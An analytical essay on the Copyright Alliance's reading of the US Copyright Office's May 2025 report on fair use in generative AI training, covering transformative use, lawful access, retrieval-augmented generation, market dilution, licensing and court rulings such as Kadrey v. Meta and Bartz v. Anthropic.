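# The Copyright Alliance's response to the US Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI training

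## The Copyright Alliance, fair use and the May 2025 report

The Copyright Alliance is a Washington lobbying group for copyright owners. In May 2025 it published a favourable response to a report on generative AI by the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that administers copyright law and advises Congress on it. Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video on request. Developers build these systems by copying enormous numbers of existing works and using them to train a model, which means repeatedly making small adjustments to improve its results on those works. The Office considered whether developers may do this without asking or paying the copyright owners. It concluded that some may and some may not, depending on what they copied, how they got it and what they built with it.

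### Whom the Alliance represents

In a July 2025 press release, the Copyright Alliance (2025) said that it speaks on copyright for more than 15,000 organizations and over two million individual creators. The release includes a disclaimer that the Alliance's views may differ from those of any particular creator or organization. The Alliance's *Individual creators* page lists 1.3 million songwriters, roughly 70% of everyone in its breakdown, compared with some 160,000 performers, 44,500 photographers and 9,000 authors. The Alliance says the organizations include book publishers, film studios, record labels, newspapers, broadcasters, sports leagues, software companies and unions.

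The Copyright Alliance (2025) told a California court in April 2025 that its members include companies that build their own AI tools. It has never asked for training to stop, but it wants developers to buy licences. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, argued to a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that the market for licensed training material was already strong and growing, and that developers did not need pirated books.

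If training is fair use, a developer owes copyright owners nothing; otherwise, it needs a licence or risks a lawsuit, and the Alliance's members have a new kind of licence to sell. In comments to the Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry, the Alliance had warned that unlicensed training would destroy licensing markets, including ones that did not exist yet, and flood the market with cheap substitutes. The Office quoted that warning in its report and analysed both harms. So when the Alliance praised the report's treatment of markets and licensing, it was praising the Office for taking up the Alliance's own concerns. The praise may still be right, but it needs checking against the report's text.

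### The four factors

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to make copies, and training a model involves making them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) found that several stages of AI development infringe copyright unless the developer has permission or a defence. The main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. The developer must prove that it applies. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that a judge must weigh together in each case, without a formula.

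Suppose a company copies 100,000 detective novels in full, trains a model on them, and sells subscriptions to a service that writes detective stories.

1. The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. The company's use is commercial, which counts against it. The judge also asks whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose or has a different character from the original. The company will say that people read novels for pleasure, whereas it used them to build a statistical model. The novelists will say that the model exists to produce detective fiction, which is what they produce. Some courts also ask whether the company came by its copies lawfully.
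2. The second factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. Novels are highly creative, which weighs against the company. A collection of repair manuals would have left it better placed.
3. The third factor is how much of the work the company took. It took all of every book, which normally weighs against fair use. It weighs less if the company needed whole books for a transformative purpose, or if the service reliably blocks users from getting protected passages out of it.
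4. The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the novels, or on their value. Readers might use the service to get at the books themselves. Publishers might have sold the company a licence. And the service might turn out so many new detective stories that human novelists lose readers, even though no single story copies any single book. Lawyers call this last theory market dilution, and it is the most contested of the three.

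If the company instead used the same novels to build a tool for linguists that traces slang through the decades and outputs only charts, its fair use defence would be much stronger. The copying would be identical, but the purpose would be plainly different and the charts wouldn't substitute for the novels. This is why neither the Office nor the Alliance would say that AI training as such is fair use, or that it isn't.

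The Supreme Court's most recent major decision on the first factor is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, from 2023, and both sides of the AI dispute have had to address it. Warhol had made a screenprint of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Decades later his foundation licensed the print to a magazine. The Court found that this licence served substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince, and that new expression did not by itself make the use transformative. It added that difference in purpose is a matter of degree, which a judge must weigh against other considerations, such as whether the use is commercial.

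### What the Alliance argued in April 2025

On 11 April, a month before the report came out, the Alliance set out its reading of *Warhol* in a brief opposing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books, which Meta had downloaded from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated copies. When Meta asked the judge to rule on fair use without a trial, the Alliance and others filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from people who are not parties to a case. Law360's *Backers Of Meta, Authors Clash Over Fair Use In AI Training* (2025) reported six groups on each side.

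The Copyright Alliance first argued that training Llama was not transformative. Meta had described its purpose as training, which is different from reading a book. The Alliance replied that training is only an intermediate step, and that courts judge copying by its ultimate purpose. It cited an earlier case about a search engine that copied photographs and shrank them to thumbnails. The court in that case considered how the thumbnails were used, which was to help people find images, and did not treat shrinking as a purpose of its own. The Alliance argued that a judge should likewise consider what Llama does, and that Llama generates text that serves the same purpose as the authors' books and competes with them. In a footnote, it also called "training" and "learning" euphemisms for copying.

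The method is sound, and the thumbnail case supports it, but it is hard to apply to Llama because people use a general-purpose language model for many things unrelated to novels or memoirs. The Alliance itself claimed only that the books and the output "often" had the same purpose. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories in May 2025* (2025) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, said at a hearing on 1 May that he considered Meta's use "highly" transformative.

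The Alliance's stronger, fallback argument was that even if training is transformative, that does not decide fair use, because transformativeness is one consideration within one of four factors. For years courts had treated it as decisive. The Alliance cited a study of decisions from 2006 to 2010 in which defendants won every time the court found their use transformative, and said it knew of only one appeals court decision between 2010 and 2023 that found a use transformative but not fair. It read *Warhol* as ending that practice and concluded, more ambitiously, that earlier rulings based on transformativeness were now suspect as precedent.

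The main one was the 2015 *Google Books* decision, in which an appeals court let Google scan millions of books to make them searchable. Meta had called it the closest match to its own case. The Alliance listed four differences. Google's search results pointed readers towards the books, whereas Llama could produce works that competed with them. Google used information about the books, while Meta also used their expression. Google, unlike Meta, had scanned legitimate copies. The fourth difference, which the Alliance called perhaps the most important, was that the *Google Books* court had found no market for licensing books to search engines, while publishers and news organizations were already selling licences to AI developers.

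Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, but Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) notes that he endorsed market dilution as a theory that could defeat fair use in later cases. The Alliance has not changed its position since. In an October 2026 brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued under almost the same heading that AI training is not transformative and that, even if it were, this would not decide the outcome.

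### The Part 3 report

The May 2025 report is Part 3 of a study of copyright and AI that the Office began in early 2023. That August the Office published a list of questions and received more than 10,000 comments from authors, technology companies, libraries and, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a class of middle school students. Part 1, published in 2024, covered digital replicas of people's voices and appearance. Part 2, published in January 2025, covered whether anyone can hold copyright in works made with AI. Part 3 is 108 pages long and covers training, the central issue in about forty lawsuits then pending, by the Alliance's count.

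The Office released the report as a "pre-publication version". According to a note at the front, the Office was responding to inquiries from Congress and interest from stakeholders, and would publish a final version in the near future, with no substantive changes expected. The Copyright Alliance's main response, *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office’s Report on Generative AI Training*, explains that the final text would only add an executive summary and cleaner formatting. The Alliance knew of no earlier report that the Office had released this way. The Office had still not published the final version more than a year later, when Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026) appeared. Neither version binds a court, though judges and members of Congress may find the analysis persuasive.

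The Office concluded that various uses of copyrighted works in training are likely to be transformative, and that when a developer deploys a model for analysis or research, the output is unlikely to replace the works it was trained on. But it also wrote that copying protected works on a huge scale, for profit, to make expressive material that competes with those works in their existing markets "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", "especially where this is accomplished through illegal access". The word "especially" makes piracy an aggravating circumstance rather than a requirement, so a developer who bought every book could still exceed those boundaries. By "established", the Office meant the limits of existing precedent, which a court could in principle extend.

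The Office thought current law could handle these issues without new legislation, and it recommended that the government let the licensing market develop on its own for now. In *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025), Stuart Levi and Mana Ghaemmaghami, lawyers at the firm Skadden, judged that both sides would find support in the report, but that the Office clearly took the view that fair use does not cover certain uses.

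The report's method is close to that of the Alliance's April brief. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that training alone is "rarely the ultimate purpose" and that a court must consider the overall use, as the Alliance had argued from the thumbnail case. The Office also accepted that a transformative use can be unfair, and said that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but would not by itself decide whether the use is fair.

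The Alliance and the Office drew different conclusions from the same method. The Alliance had told the court flatly that Meta's use was not transformative. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* quotes the Office's statement that training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". Meta's Llama fits that description well. The Office declined to comment on particular cases, so it never said that Meta's training was transformative, but its statement is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's argument. The Office also treated the older precedents as still useful, and relied repeatedly on *Google Books* two years after *Warhol*. The Alliance had argued that a licensing market very clearly existed, while the Office found that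 agreements were emerging fast in some sectors but were only inconsistently available overall.

### May 2025

The Copyright Office released the report on 9 May 2025, between the dismissals of two senior officials. On the evening of 8 May, the White House dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, whose institution houses the Office. On the afternoon of Saturday 10 May, it emailed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office, that her position was "terminated effective immediately", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Terminates US Copyright Office Director in New Shakeup* (2025). Hayden had appointed Perlmutter in 2020. Perlmutter sued on 22 May, and the Alliance published its main response to the report on 29 May.

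Some observers guessed that Perlmutter lost her job because of the report. Moss (2025) thinks it more likely that the Office rushed the report out after Hayden's removal, before new leadership could delay or suppress it. The dates fit either account, or both. In its response, the Copyright Alliance called the reasons for the pre-publication release irrelevant to the report's substance and addressed five points in the Office's analysis, beginning with the purpose of AI training.

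## How the Alliance read the report on the purpose of AI training

Rachel Kim's post for the Copyright Alliance opens by defending the Copyright Office. The Alliance called the report nonpartisan and unbiased, and denied that the Office had tried to "pick winners or losers". It said critics were unhappy because the Office had not agreed with them at every turn. The Alliance's Keith Kupferschmid told NPR that the report was "very even keeled", as quoted in Michigan Public's *The U.S. Copyright Office used to be fairly low-drama. Not anymore*.

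The Alliance said it "may not like or fully agree with" the Office's analysis of transformative use, but thought the Office had generally got it right. It didn't specify its disagreements, though its flat denial in April that training Llama was transformative suggests one.

"Balanced" fairly describes the outcome. The U.S. Copyright Office did not side entirely with owners or developers, and it found strong claims of public benefit on both sides. On the disputed legal questions, though, it agreed with owners more often than with developers. It rejected two of the developers' main arguments about purpose and accepted market dilution, which it called "uncharted territory". The Mass Law Blog concluded that the report gives courts a framework for rejecting broad fair use claims, and noted that the authors suing Meta cited it to their judge on the next business day. The Alliance's explanation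 of the criticism also does not fit *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office’s Report on AI*, in which Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group on technology policy, called the Office's main conclusions "generally correct" but attacked the reasoning behind them.

Two of the Alliance's five points concern market dilution and licensing. The other three concern what developers do with the works they copy.

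### What *Warhol* decided

The Alliance and the Office both rely on *Warhol* for the idea that a judge must look at the ultimate purpose of copying. In that case, the Supreme Court judged only the Warhol Foundation's licensing of the print to a magazine, not Warhol's making of it, so other uses of the same print could still be fair. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that the foundation might well have had a good defence if it had shown the print in a nonprofit museum or in a book about 20th-century art.

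The Court also explained why changing a work is not enough. A novelist has the exclusive right to authorize a film of the novel, even though a film changes a novel a great deal. That right would be worth little if any new expression or further purpose made a copy transformative. A copier may also need to justify using someone else's work. A parodist has to copy some of the song she is mocking, because the joke depends on that song. Warhol's foundation offered no reason for using Goldsmith's photograph beyond the new meaning Warhol had given it.

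AI developers argued that training was justified. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model needs huge amounts of material, which nobody could license individually. The Association of American Publishers answered that no particular book is necessary, since a developer can usually substitute another. The Office agreed with the association that a general-purpose model does not need any specific work, but accepted that developers may need internet-scale data, including many entire works, to match the performance of current models.

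### Transformative use as a scale

The Office then placed different kinds of training on a scale of how transformative they are. Near one end is a language model that a developer trains on posts, articles and books but uses only for content moderation, which does not serve the books' educational purpose. At the other end is an image model with extra training on a popular animated series, which its developer uses to draw the show's characters. The Office found it hard to see this as transformative unless the images were meant as commentary or parody. Between them are models that make new material for the same audience as the works they were trained on, without closely copying any one work. The Office called such uses "at best, modestly transformative". Its example was an audio model trained on sound recordings to generate new recordings, which would satisfy "the same consumer desire for entertainment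 and enjoyment".

The Copyright Alliance quoted both passages accurately and was right that the Office looks to the ultimate purpose. But it left out the next sentence, in which the Office said that using the same audio model to remove unwanted distortion from recordings would be more transformative. So in this example, how transformative the use is depends on what the model is for, not simply on whether the developer trained it on music.

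The Alliance also left out the Office's discussion of general-purpose models. The Office compared copies of *The Big Sleep*, Raymond Chandler's detective novel, with a language model that can translate emails and correct grammar, and found it hard not to see a transformation. In its post, the Alliance reported that training will be transformative "in some cases", but did not mention that the Office expected this often to be true of large, general-purpose models, or that it thought research tools had the strongest claim to being transformative.

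Some of the Alliance's paraphrases also go further than the report. According to the Alliance, the Office found that modestly transformative use is "often the case" with generative AI, but the Office wrote only that "many uses fall somewhere in between" its two extremes. The Alliance concluded that when a developer trains a model to generate similar output, the purposes will often be close enough "to preclude a finding of transformativeness". The Office came close to that conclusion only for output substantially similar to particular works, and it allowed that the music model's use might be modestly transformative. The difference could matter in court, because a judge can weigh even a modestly transformative purpose against the other factors.

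The post accurately describes the report's view of safeguards. The Office thought that training might be more transformative if the developer effectively prevented its system from reproducing protected passages, or from producing expressive works at all.

### Models that pass through many hands

Public Knowledge thinks this approach does not work for general-purpose models. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it, and an unrelated user may prompt it. Developers have adapted Llama to identify biomarkers in tumours and to help conservators study centuries-old artworks. If a user then makes an adapted version of Llama write something that competes with a book in the training data, Public Knowledge asks whether the original training retroactively becomes unfair, and whether the cancer tool now infringes copyright too. It accuses the Office of treating everything from training to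 prompting as if one entity controlled it.

That accusation is too strong. The U.S. Copyright Office described how Meta and others release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download and adapt. It noted that one version of Llama 3 was downloaded more than six million times in a month. Its discussion of commercial use also said that different entities may compile the data, train the model and distribute it, so a judge must identify each use precisely.

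Public Knowledge also reads *Warhol* as having retroactively made the prints themselves less transformative. The Office thinks the Court judged the magazine licence but not the making of the prints. If courts treat AI the same way, a company that adapts Llama to imitate an animated series and the cancer researchers will each have to defend only their own copying.

The original developer of an open model is a harder case. The Office held that a judge must consider training in the context of the overall use, but an open model has no single overall use, and the Office did not explain how to weigh what other people do with it. Its best answer is to look at the developer's own choices, including its choice of safeguards. The Office observed that developers of image models could train on footage from street-view and security cameras but often choose stock photographs, which suggests that they want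 expressive pictures. This approach works well for a music generator but much less well for Llama, which has so many uses. The Alliance replied only that an AI company cannot give itself a different purpose by declaring one. That is true, but it doesn't tell a judge which of a model's many purposes to consider, so Public Knowledge has found a real gap.

### Lawful access

The Copyright Alliance wrote that, in the Office's view, access to the works belongs under the first factor and should weigh against fair use "where [training] is accomplished through illegal access". The Alliance substituted "[training]" for the Office's "this", which referred to the commercial use of vast troves of works to produce competing material, and omitted the word "especially" before the phrase. The Office had described illegal access as an aggravating circumstance of that kind of use, but the Alliance's version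 applies to training in general. The Alliance also left out the Office's qualification that piracy does not settle whether a use is fair.

Public Knowledge rejects even the qualified version as self-defeating, arguing that a developer with the owner's permission would not need fair use. But permission to read a work is different from permission to copy it. Someone who buys a novel has lawful access to it but still needs a licence or a defence to copy it into a training set.

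Public Knowledge is right that the statute never mentions lawful access, but the four factors are not exclusive, and the first covers the "character" of a use. The U.S. Copyright Office cited a 1985 case, *Harper & Row v. Nation*, in which the Supreme Court treated a magazine's knowing use of a "purloined manuscript" as relevant to that character. The Office acknowledged that the Court had more recently doubted whether bad faith matters to fair use at all, but answered that the earlier disputes about bad faith involved people who went ahead after an owner refused permission, whereas piracy also overrides the owner's right to control access. The law is unsettled, but Public Knowledge goes too far in saying that the case law offers no support.

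It also points out that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets people break digital locks for approved fair uses. Those are exemptions from a general ban on breaking locks, and the Office reviews them every three years. The ban suggests that Congress meant to protect access separately from copying.

Public Knowledge has a better point about contracts. Publishers often sell digital works on terms that forbid uses the law would otherwise allow. If breaking those terms made access unlawful, owners could use contracts to take away fair use. The Office mentioned suggestions that ignoring an owner's terms should count against a developer, but did not adopt them. The rulings that Public Knowledge cites, in *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, do not contradict the Office. By Public Knowledge's own account, the judges held that using pirated copies did not necessarily make training unfair, which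 is roughly what the Office had written.

### Human learning and "non-expressive" use

Developers had argued that training is transformative because it resembles the way people learn from books. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that the law does not excuse all copying for learning. A student may not copy every book in a library to learn from them, and has to buy or borrow lawful copies. The Office also thought the comparison misleading. People keep imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and histories, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

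The student example is convincing. The contrast with memory is weaker because it compares what a person remembers with the copies a developer makes during training. A closer comparison would be between a person's memory and the finished model. Elsewhere, the Office acknowledged a dispute over how much models retain. Meta had cited a study that found a memorization rate of about one percent for one model, and the Office replied that even this might not be trivial, given the size of the datasets. The point about speed and scale holds regardless of how much the model retains.

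The Copyright Alliance reported this reasoning accurately and added the economic argument that people who learn from creative works often pay for them, for instance by buying a book or a museum ticket. It asked whether AI companies wanted greater privileges for computers than for people. The question resembles the Office's remark that copying should not be given more latitude "simply because it is done by a computer".

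Developers also argued that training is "non-expressive". Anthropic had told the Office that it uses works to analyse statistical relationships between words, and that this has nothing to do with the works' expressive purpose. The Office replied that language models absorb how writers select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". It concluded that training is not "non-expressive" where people use the resulting model to generate expressive content, or where the model may reproduce protected expression. The Alliance quoted this condition in full.

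The Alliance presented both of the Office's replies as debunking "false narratives". The replies defeat the claim that training is *inherently* transformative, but they leave open whether any particular training is. Two pages earlier, the Office had written that training a foundation model will often be transformative.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The Alliance's position differs most from the report's on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up outside documents before it answers. Some developers copy documents into a database in advance, as the researchers who introduced the technique did with a copy of Wikipedia cut into 100-word pieces. Other systems search the web when a user asks a question. If a user asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, Anthropic's Claude can write search queries, collect the full text of articles from CBS, *Billboard*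 and others, and answer from them. The U.S. Copyright Office found that both methods involve copying.

The report treated retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) separately because a RAG system retrieves particular works relevant to a question, whereas general training uses a large and varied collection for many tasks. It said RAG is "less likely to be transformative" where the purpose is to summarize or abridge the retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than provide hyperlinks. It compared such summaries with earlier services that courts had ruled against, including one whose "abstracts" of news articles were mostly direct translations. On market effects, it reasoned that RAG answers may be more likely to contain protected expression, and that a reader satisfied with the answer will not pay for the original.

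The Copyright Alliance put the Office's discussion of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) under a heading that calls RAG "Very Likely Infringing" and says it "Does Not Qualify for the Fair Use Exception". The text below the heading says the Office considers RAG output too similar to the retrieved works to be transformative, and the harm "definite". The Office had used more tentative wording ("less likely", "can" and "may") and had tied its doubts about transformativeness to summaries and abridgments. Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* kept that limit when describing the passage.

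The limit matters because the answer to the Emmys question is a fact, and copyright does not protect facts. The *Google Books* court held that losing a sale because a search result supplied a fact is not a harm that copyright covers. The Office noted this in a footnote without applying it to RAG, but the Alliance's heading makes no exception for it. The heading is also hard to reconcile with the Alliance's praise for the Office's refusal to treat any use as categorically fair. If fair use must be decided case by case, RAG cannot be categorically unfair either.

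The Alliance was right that the Office sounded firmer about RAG than about training. In comments from October 2025, the Alliance described the passage more cautiously, citing the report only for "a discussion" of RAG and its implications for infringement (Copyright Alliance, 2025).

### Other owners' groups

The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, had more reason than most to overstate the passage on RAG, but it quoted the sentence with its condition intact. It was less pleased with the rest of the report. In a statement released late on the Friday the report came out, according to MediaPost's *The AI Copyright Dodge*, it said it would have preferred "a stronger conclusion" on training with news content. It also regretted that the Office had made no definitive statement on transformative use, an approach the Copyright Alliance had praised as balanced.

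The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, was more reserved. Its *MPA Statement on U.S. Copyright Office’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) praised the Office for recognizing the importance of "case-by-case application" but endorsed no particular finding. The Authors Guild's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 3 of AI Report* agreed with the Copyright Alliance that the Office had not taken sides.

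Others simplified the report more than the Alliance did. In its *Statement on the Firing of Shira Perlmutter* (2025), the Writers Guild of America East endorsed what it took to be the Office's view, that companies exceed fair use when they train on works accessed without authorization. This summary omits commercial competition, which was central to the Office's sentence. On the developers' side, Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, took the Office to be suggesting that training is generally not transformative, although the Office had written nearly the opposite about foundation models.

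## Market dilution and licensing: the Alliance's case, its critics and the courts

The Supreme Court has twice called the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the most important part of fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three ways AI training might harm that market: lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing.

### Lost sales

Lost sales are the least disputed market harm. If users can easily get a model to produce near copies of works in its training data, some people will take the copy instead of buying the original. The National Association of Broadcasters told the Copyright Office about an AI system that reproduced a local station's news stories almost word for word. The Office also thought that building a training library from pirated books harms the market for access to those books. It found lost sales especially clear for datasets that companies create for training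 models, because AI developers are the main or only customers.

Most AI output is not a near copy of anything, though, and several developers told the Office that the fourth factor covers only harm from near copies. Meta accepted that AI might produce works "of the same type" that compete with the originals, but said the law does not count this kind of competition.

### The Office's argument for market dilution

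The Office disagreed. It began with the statute, under which judges must consider "the effect of the use upon the potential market" for a work, and read this as covering any effect, whether or not the competing works are copies. The Supreme Court has also told judges to ask what would happen if many people did what the defendant did. The Office then predicted that the speed and volume of AI output may swamp the market for the kinds of work in the training data. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from, and will have more trouble finding them. The statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular, and on this account each human-written novel does lose sales, even though no AI novel resembles it.

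The Office acknowledged that market dilution was "uncharted territory", and it offered little evidence that the harm had already happened. Its main example was a man whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. That money would otherwise have gone to other musicians. But the listening was fake, so the case provides little evidence about whether audiences will choose AI music over human music.

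### The Alliance's defence and *Sony v. Universal*

In its 2023 comments, the Copyright Alliance argued that generative AI often harms a creator's whole body of work, or the wider market, and so weakens the incentive to create. In its response to the report, the Alliance called the harm "never-seen-before", which would explain why earlier cases did not recognize it. It also argued that the theory fits existing law, because the Supreme Court had already considered in *Sony v. Universal* what would happen if a use became "widespread and unrestricted".

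In *Sony* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers were taping television programmes. The Court asked whether the practice would hurt the studios if it became widespread, found that they had not shown it would, and held that taping a programme to watch later was fair use. *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the dilution theory, says the decision later benefited both consumers and creators.

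*Sony* helps the Alliance less than the Alliance suggests. It allows a judge to consider the total harm if many people did the same thing, which matters a great deal for AI. But it doesn't settle whether competition from works that copy nothing is the kind of harm that counts against fair use. The copyright owners in *Sony* also predicted serious damage from a new technology, and they lost because they didn't prove it.

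The Alliance also overstated the Office's position in two places. It wrote that the Office "recognizes that it is unjust" for AI-generated works to dilute demand for human ones, but the Office made a prediction about markets and did not call the result unjust. It also quoted the Office as saying that style "does capture protectible elements of an original work of authorship". The Office wrote that copyright does not protect style as a separate element, and added in a footnote that there "may" be cases where copying a style captures protectible elements.

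### A royalty pool with AI tracks in it

Streaming royalties are the easiest place to see how dilution would work. In a hypothetical example, a service pays musicians $1 million a month from a fixed pool, divided according to each track's share of plays. Listeners play 100 million tracks a month, all by humans, and one musician gets a million of those plays. AI tracks then take 3% of plays, either by replacing plays of human tracks evenly across the service or by adding new plays.

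| | Total plays | Human plays | Payment per play | The musician's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tracks | 100 million | 100 million | 1.00 cent | $10,000 |
| AI plays replace human plays | 100 million | 97 million | 1.00 cent | $9,700 |
| AI plays come on top | 103.1 million | 100 million | 0.97 cents | $9,700 |

The musician loses $300 either way. In the last row, she is paid less even though nobody has stopped listening to her. If AI tracks brought in enough new subscribers to enlarge the pool by about 3.1%, she would lose nothing. The loss could also be spread much less evenly. If all 3 million replaced plays came from a genre such as sleep music, with 10 million plays a month, musicians in that genre would lose 30% of their income and other musicians would lose nothing.

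In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. This is evidence against the simplest version of the dilution argument, in which new works take a share of the audience that matches their share of uploads. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine streams of AI tracks would be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams, and there would be very little dilution on a service that withheld royalties for fraudulent ones.

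However, the figures don't show that dilution is harmless, because Deezer tries to prevent it by labeling AI tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. The figures also don't show which musicians bear the loss, or whether unlicensed copying caused it. The cause matters for fair use because the fourth factor concerns the effect of the *copying*, and a music generator trained entirely on licensed songs could produce just as many tracks. To blame unlicensed copying, a copyright owner would have to show that the generator would have been worse, or would not have existed, without it.

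### Competition from works that copy nothing

Critics of the market dilution theory mainly object that copyright gives an author control over copies of a work, not over competing works. Public Knowledge points out that students in creative writing classes read novels and later publish their own, that digital cameras let amateurs sell pictures to news organizations, and that GarageBand, Apple's music software, lets people record songs at home. All of these put more works on the market, and nobody thinks they infringe. Public Knowledge also quotes law professor Edward Lee, who says the theory would turn copyright into "a general monopoly against competition posed by noninfringing works".

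The examples are weaker than Lee's point. A court considers the fourth factor only when someone has copied a work and needs a defence. The student who reads a novel and the amateur with a camera have not copied a work, so the market dilution theory would never apply to them, whereas an AI developer has made copies, often of entire books.

Lee's objection still stands after this answer, because courts do not count every loss that follows from copying. In *Google Books*, the court excluded sales lost to facts in search results. A critic can reasonably ask why a sale lost to a new and dissimilar novel should be different, when the novel's author has taken nothing protected either. Meta made a related argument from *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. The court held that this was fair use although the new games competed with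 Sega's. The Office distinguished such cases because the copying removed a functional obstacle to competition. The difference is real, since Accolade wanted the unprotected parts of the code, while the Office thinks AI developers want the expression in books. But it concerns the purpose of copying and doesn't fully explain why dissimilar output counts as market harm.

Public Knowledge also quotes the Supreme Court's statement that judges may not presume market harm when a use goes beyond "mere duplication for commercial purposes". Under that rule, a copyright owner can still argue dilution but needs evidence to win on it.

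### Lost licensing and the charge of circularity

The Office's third kind of harm is the loss of the fee that a developer would have paid for permission. But the developer owed that fee only if it needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide. If judges always counted the unpaid fee, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

The Office took its answer from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1990s case about an oil company whose researchers photocopied journal articles. The appeals court recognized the problem and counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers were already selling photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, so Texaco lost. Applying the same test to AI, the Office found that licensing markets exist or are likely to develop for some sectors and some kinds of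 training, particularly where large companies control catalogues of high-quality work. It was unsure about the rest. It concluded that the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed use where developers can get licences that meet their needs, but may favour fair use where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, because there is then no market to harm.

This reduces the circularity but does not remove it. Katherine Lee and other scholars had told the Office that a licensing market counts in the owner's favour, yet cannot develop if the copying is fair use. Conversely, some developers buy licences because they fear losing in court, and the owner then cites those licences in court as proof of a market.

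Even if training were plainly fair use, developers would still pay for archives that are not on the open web and for reliable deliveries of new material. Shutterstock, a stock photography company, made $104 million from AI licensing in a single year, and its chief executive said that customers wanted images with good descriptions as well as a lawful source. Part of that market would survive a ruling for the developers. But it is mostly a market for access and service, and its existence doesn't prove that someone who trains on a public web page has deprived the owner of a fee.

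### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in June 2025 and disagreed about dilution. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many new books, and said that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, reasoning that one person with a language model can produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought the market for ordinary romance and spy novels could suffer badly.

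Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta. He found its use highly transformative and said that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a news item from a site that tracks AI copyright cases. The Office had written, citing a New York appeals court, that owners may have to identify the relevant markets but "need not present empirical data". Chhabria's ruling suggests that this is poor advice for an owner facing a developer with a strong claim that its use is transformative.

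Both judges ruled against the authors on lost licensing. Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books as training material. Chhabria held that an unpaid fee for a transformative use does not count as market harm, because that reasoning would be circular. The Office's report did not exclude lost licensing fees on either ground, so it conflicts with both rulings on this point.

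In its October 2026 brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance answered the two rulings by arguing that licensing markets for AI training are robust, that harm to them counts, and that the developers' reliance on *Kadrey* and *Bartz* is "misplaced" because earlier fair use cases do not dictate the outcome of later ones. This is a fair answer to *Kadrey*, which was decided on what thirteen authors had failed to prove. It is less convincing against the rulings on lost licensing, which concerned what the law counts as harm and would apply no matter how many licensing deals the authors had shown.

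### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first appeals court ruling on AI training. The case concerned Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for legal questions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the search engine, each pairing a legal question with passages from court decisions. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes on its Westlaw service. The trial court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

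Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. It advertised comparisons between the two products, and some law firms switched. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair. According to the R Street Institute, the court found that the use was "minimally transformative, at best" and had harmed Thomson Reuters.

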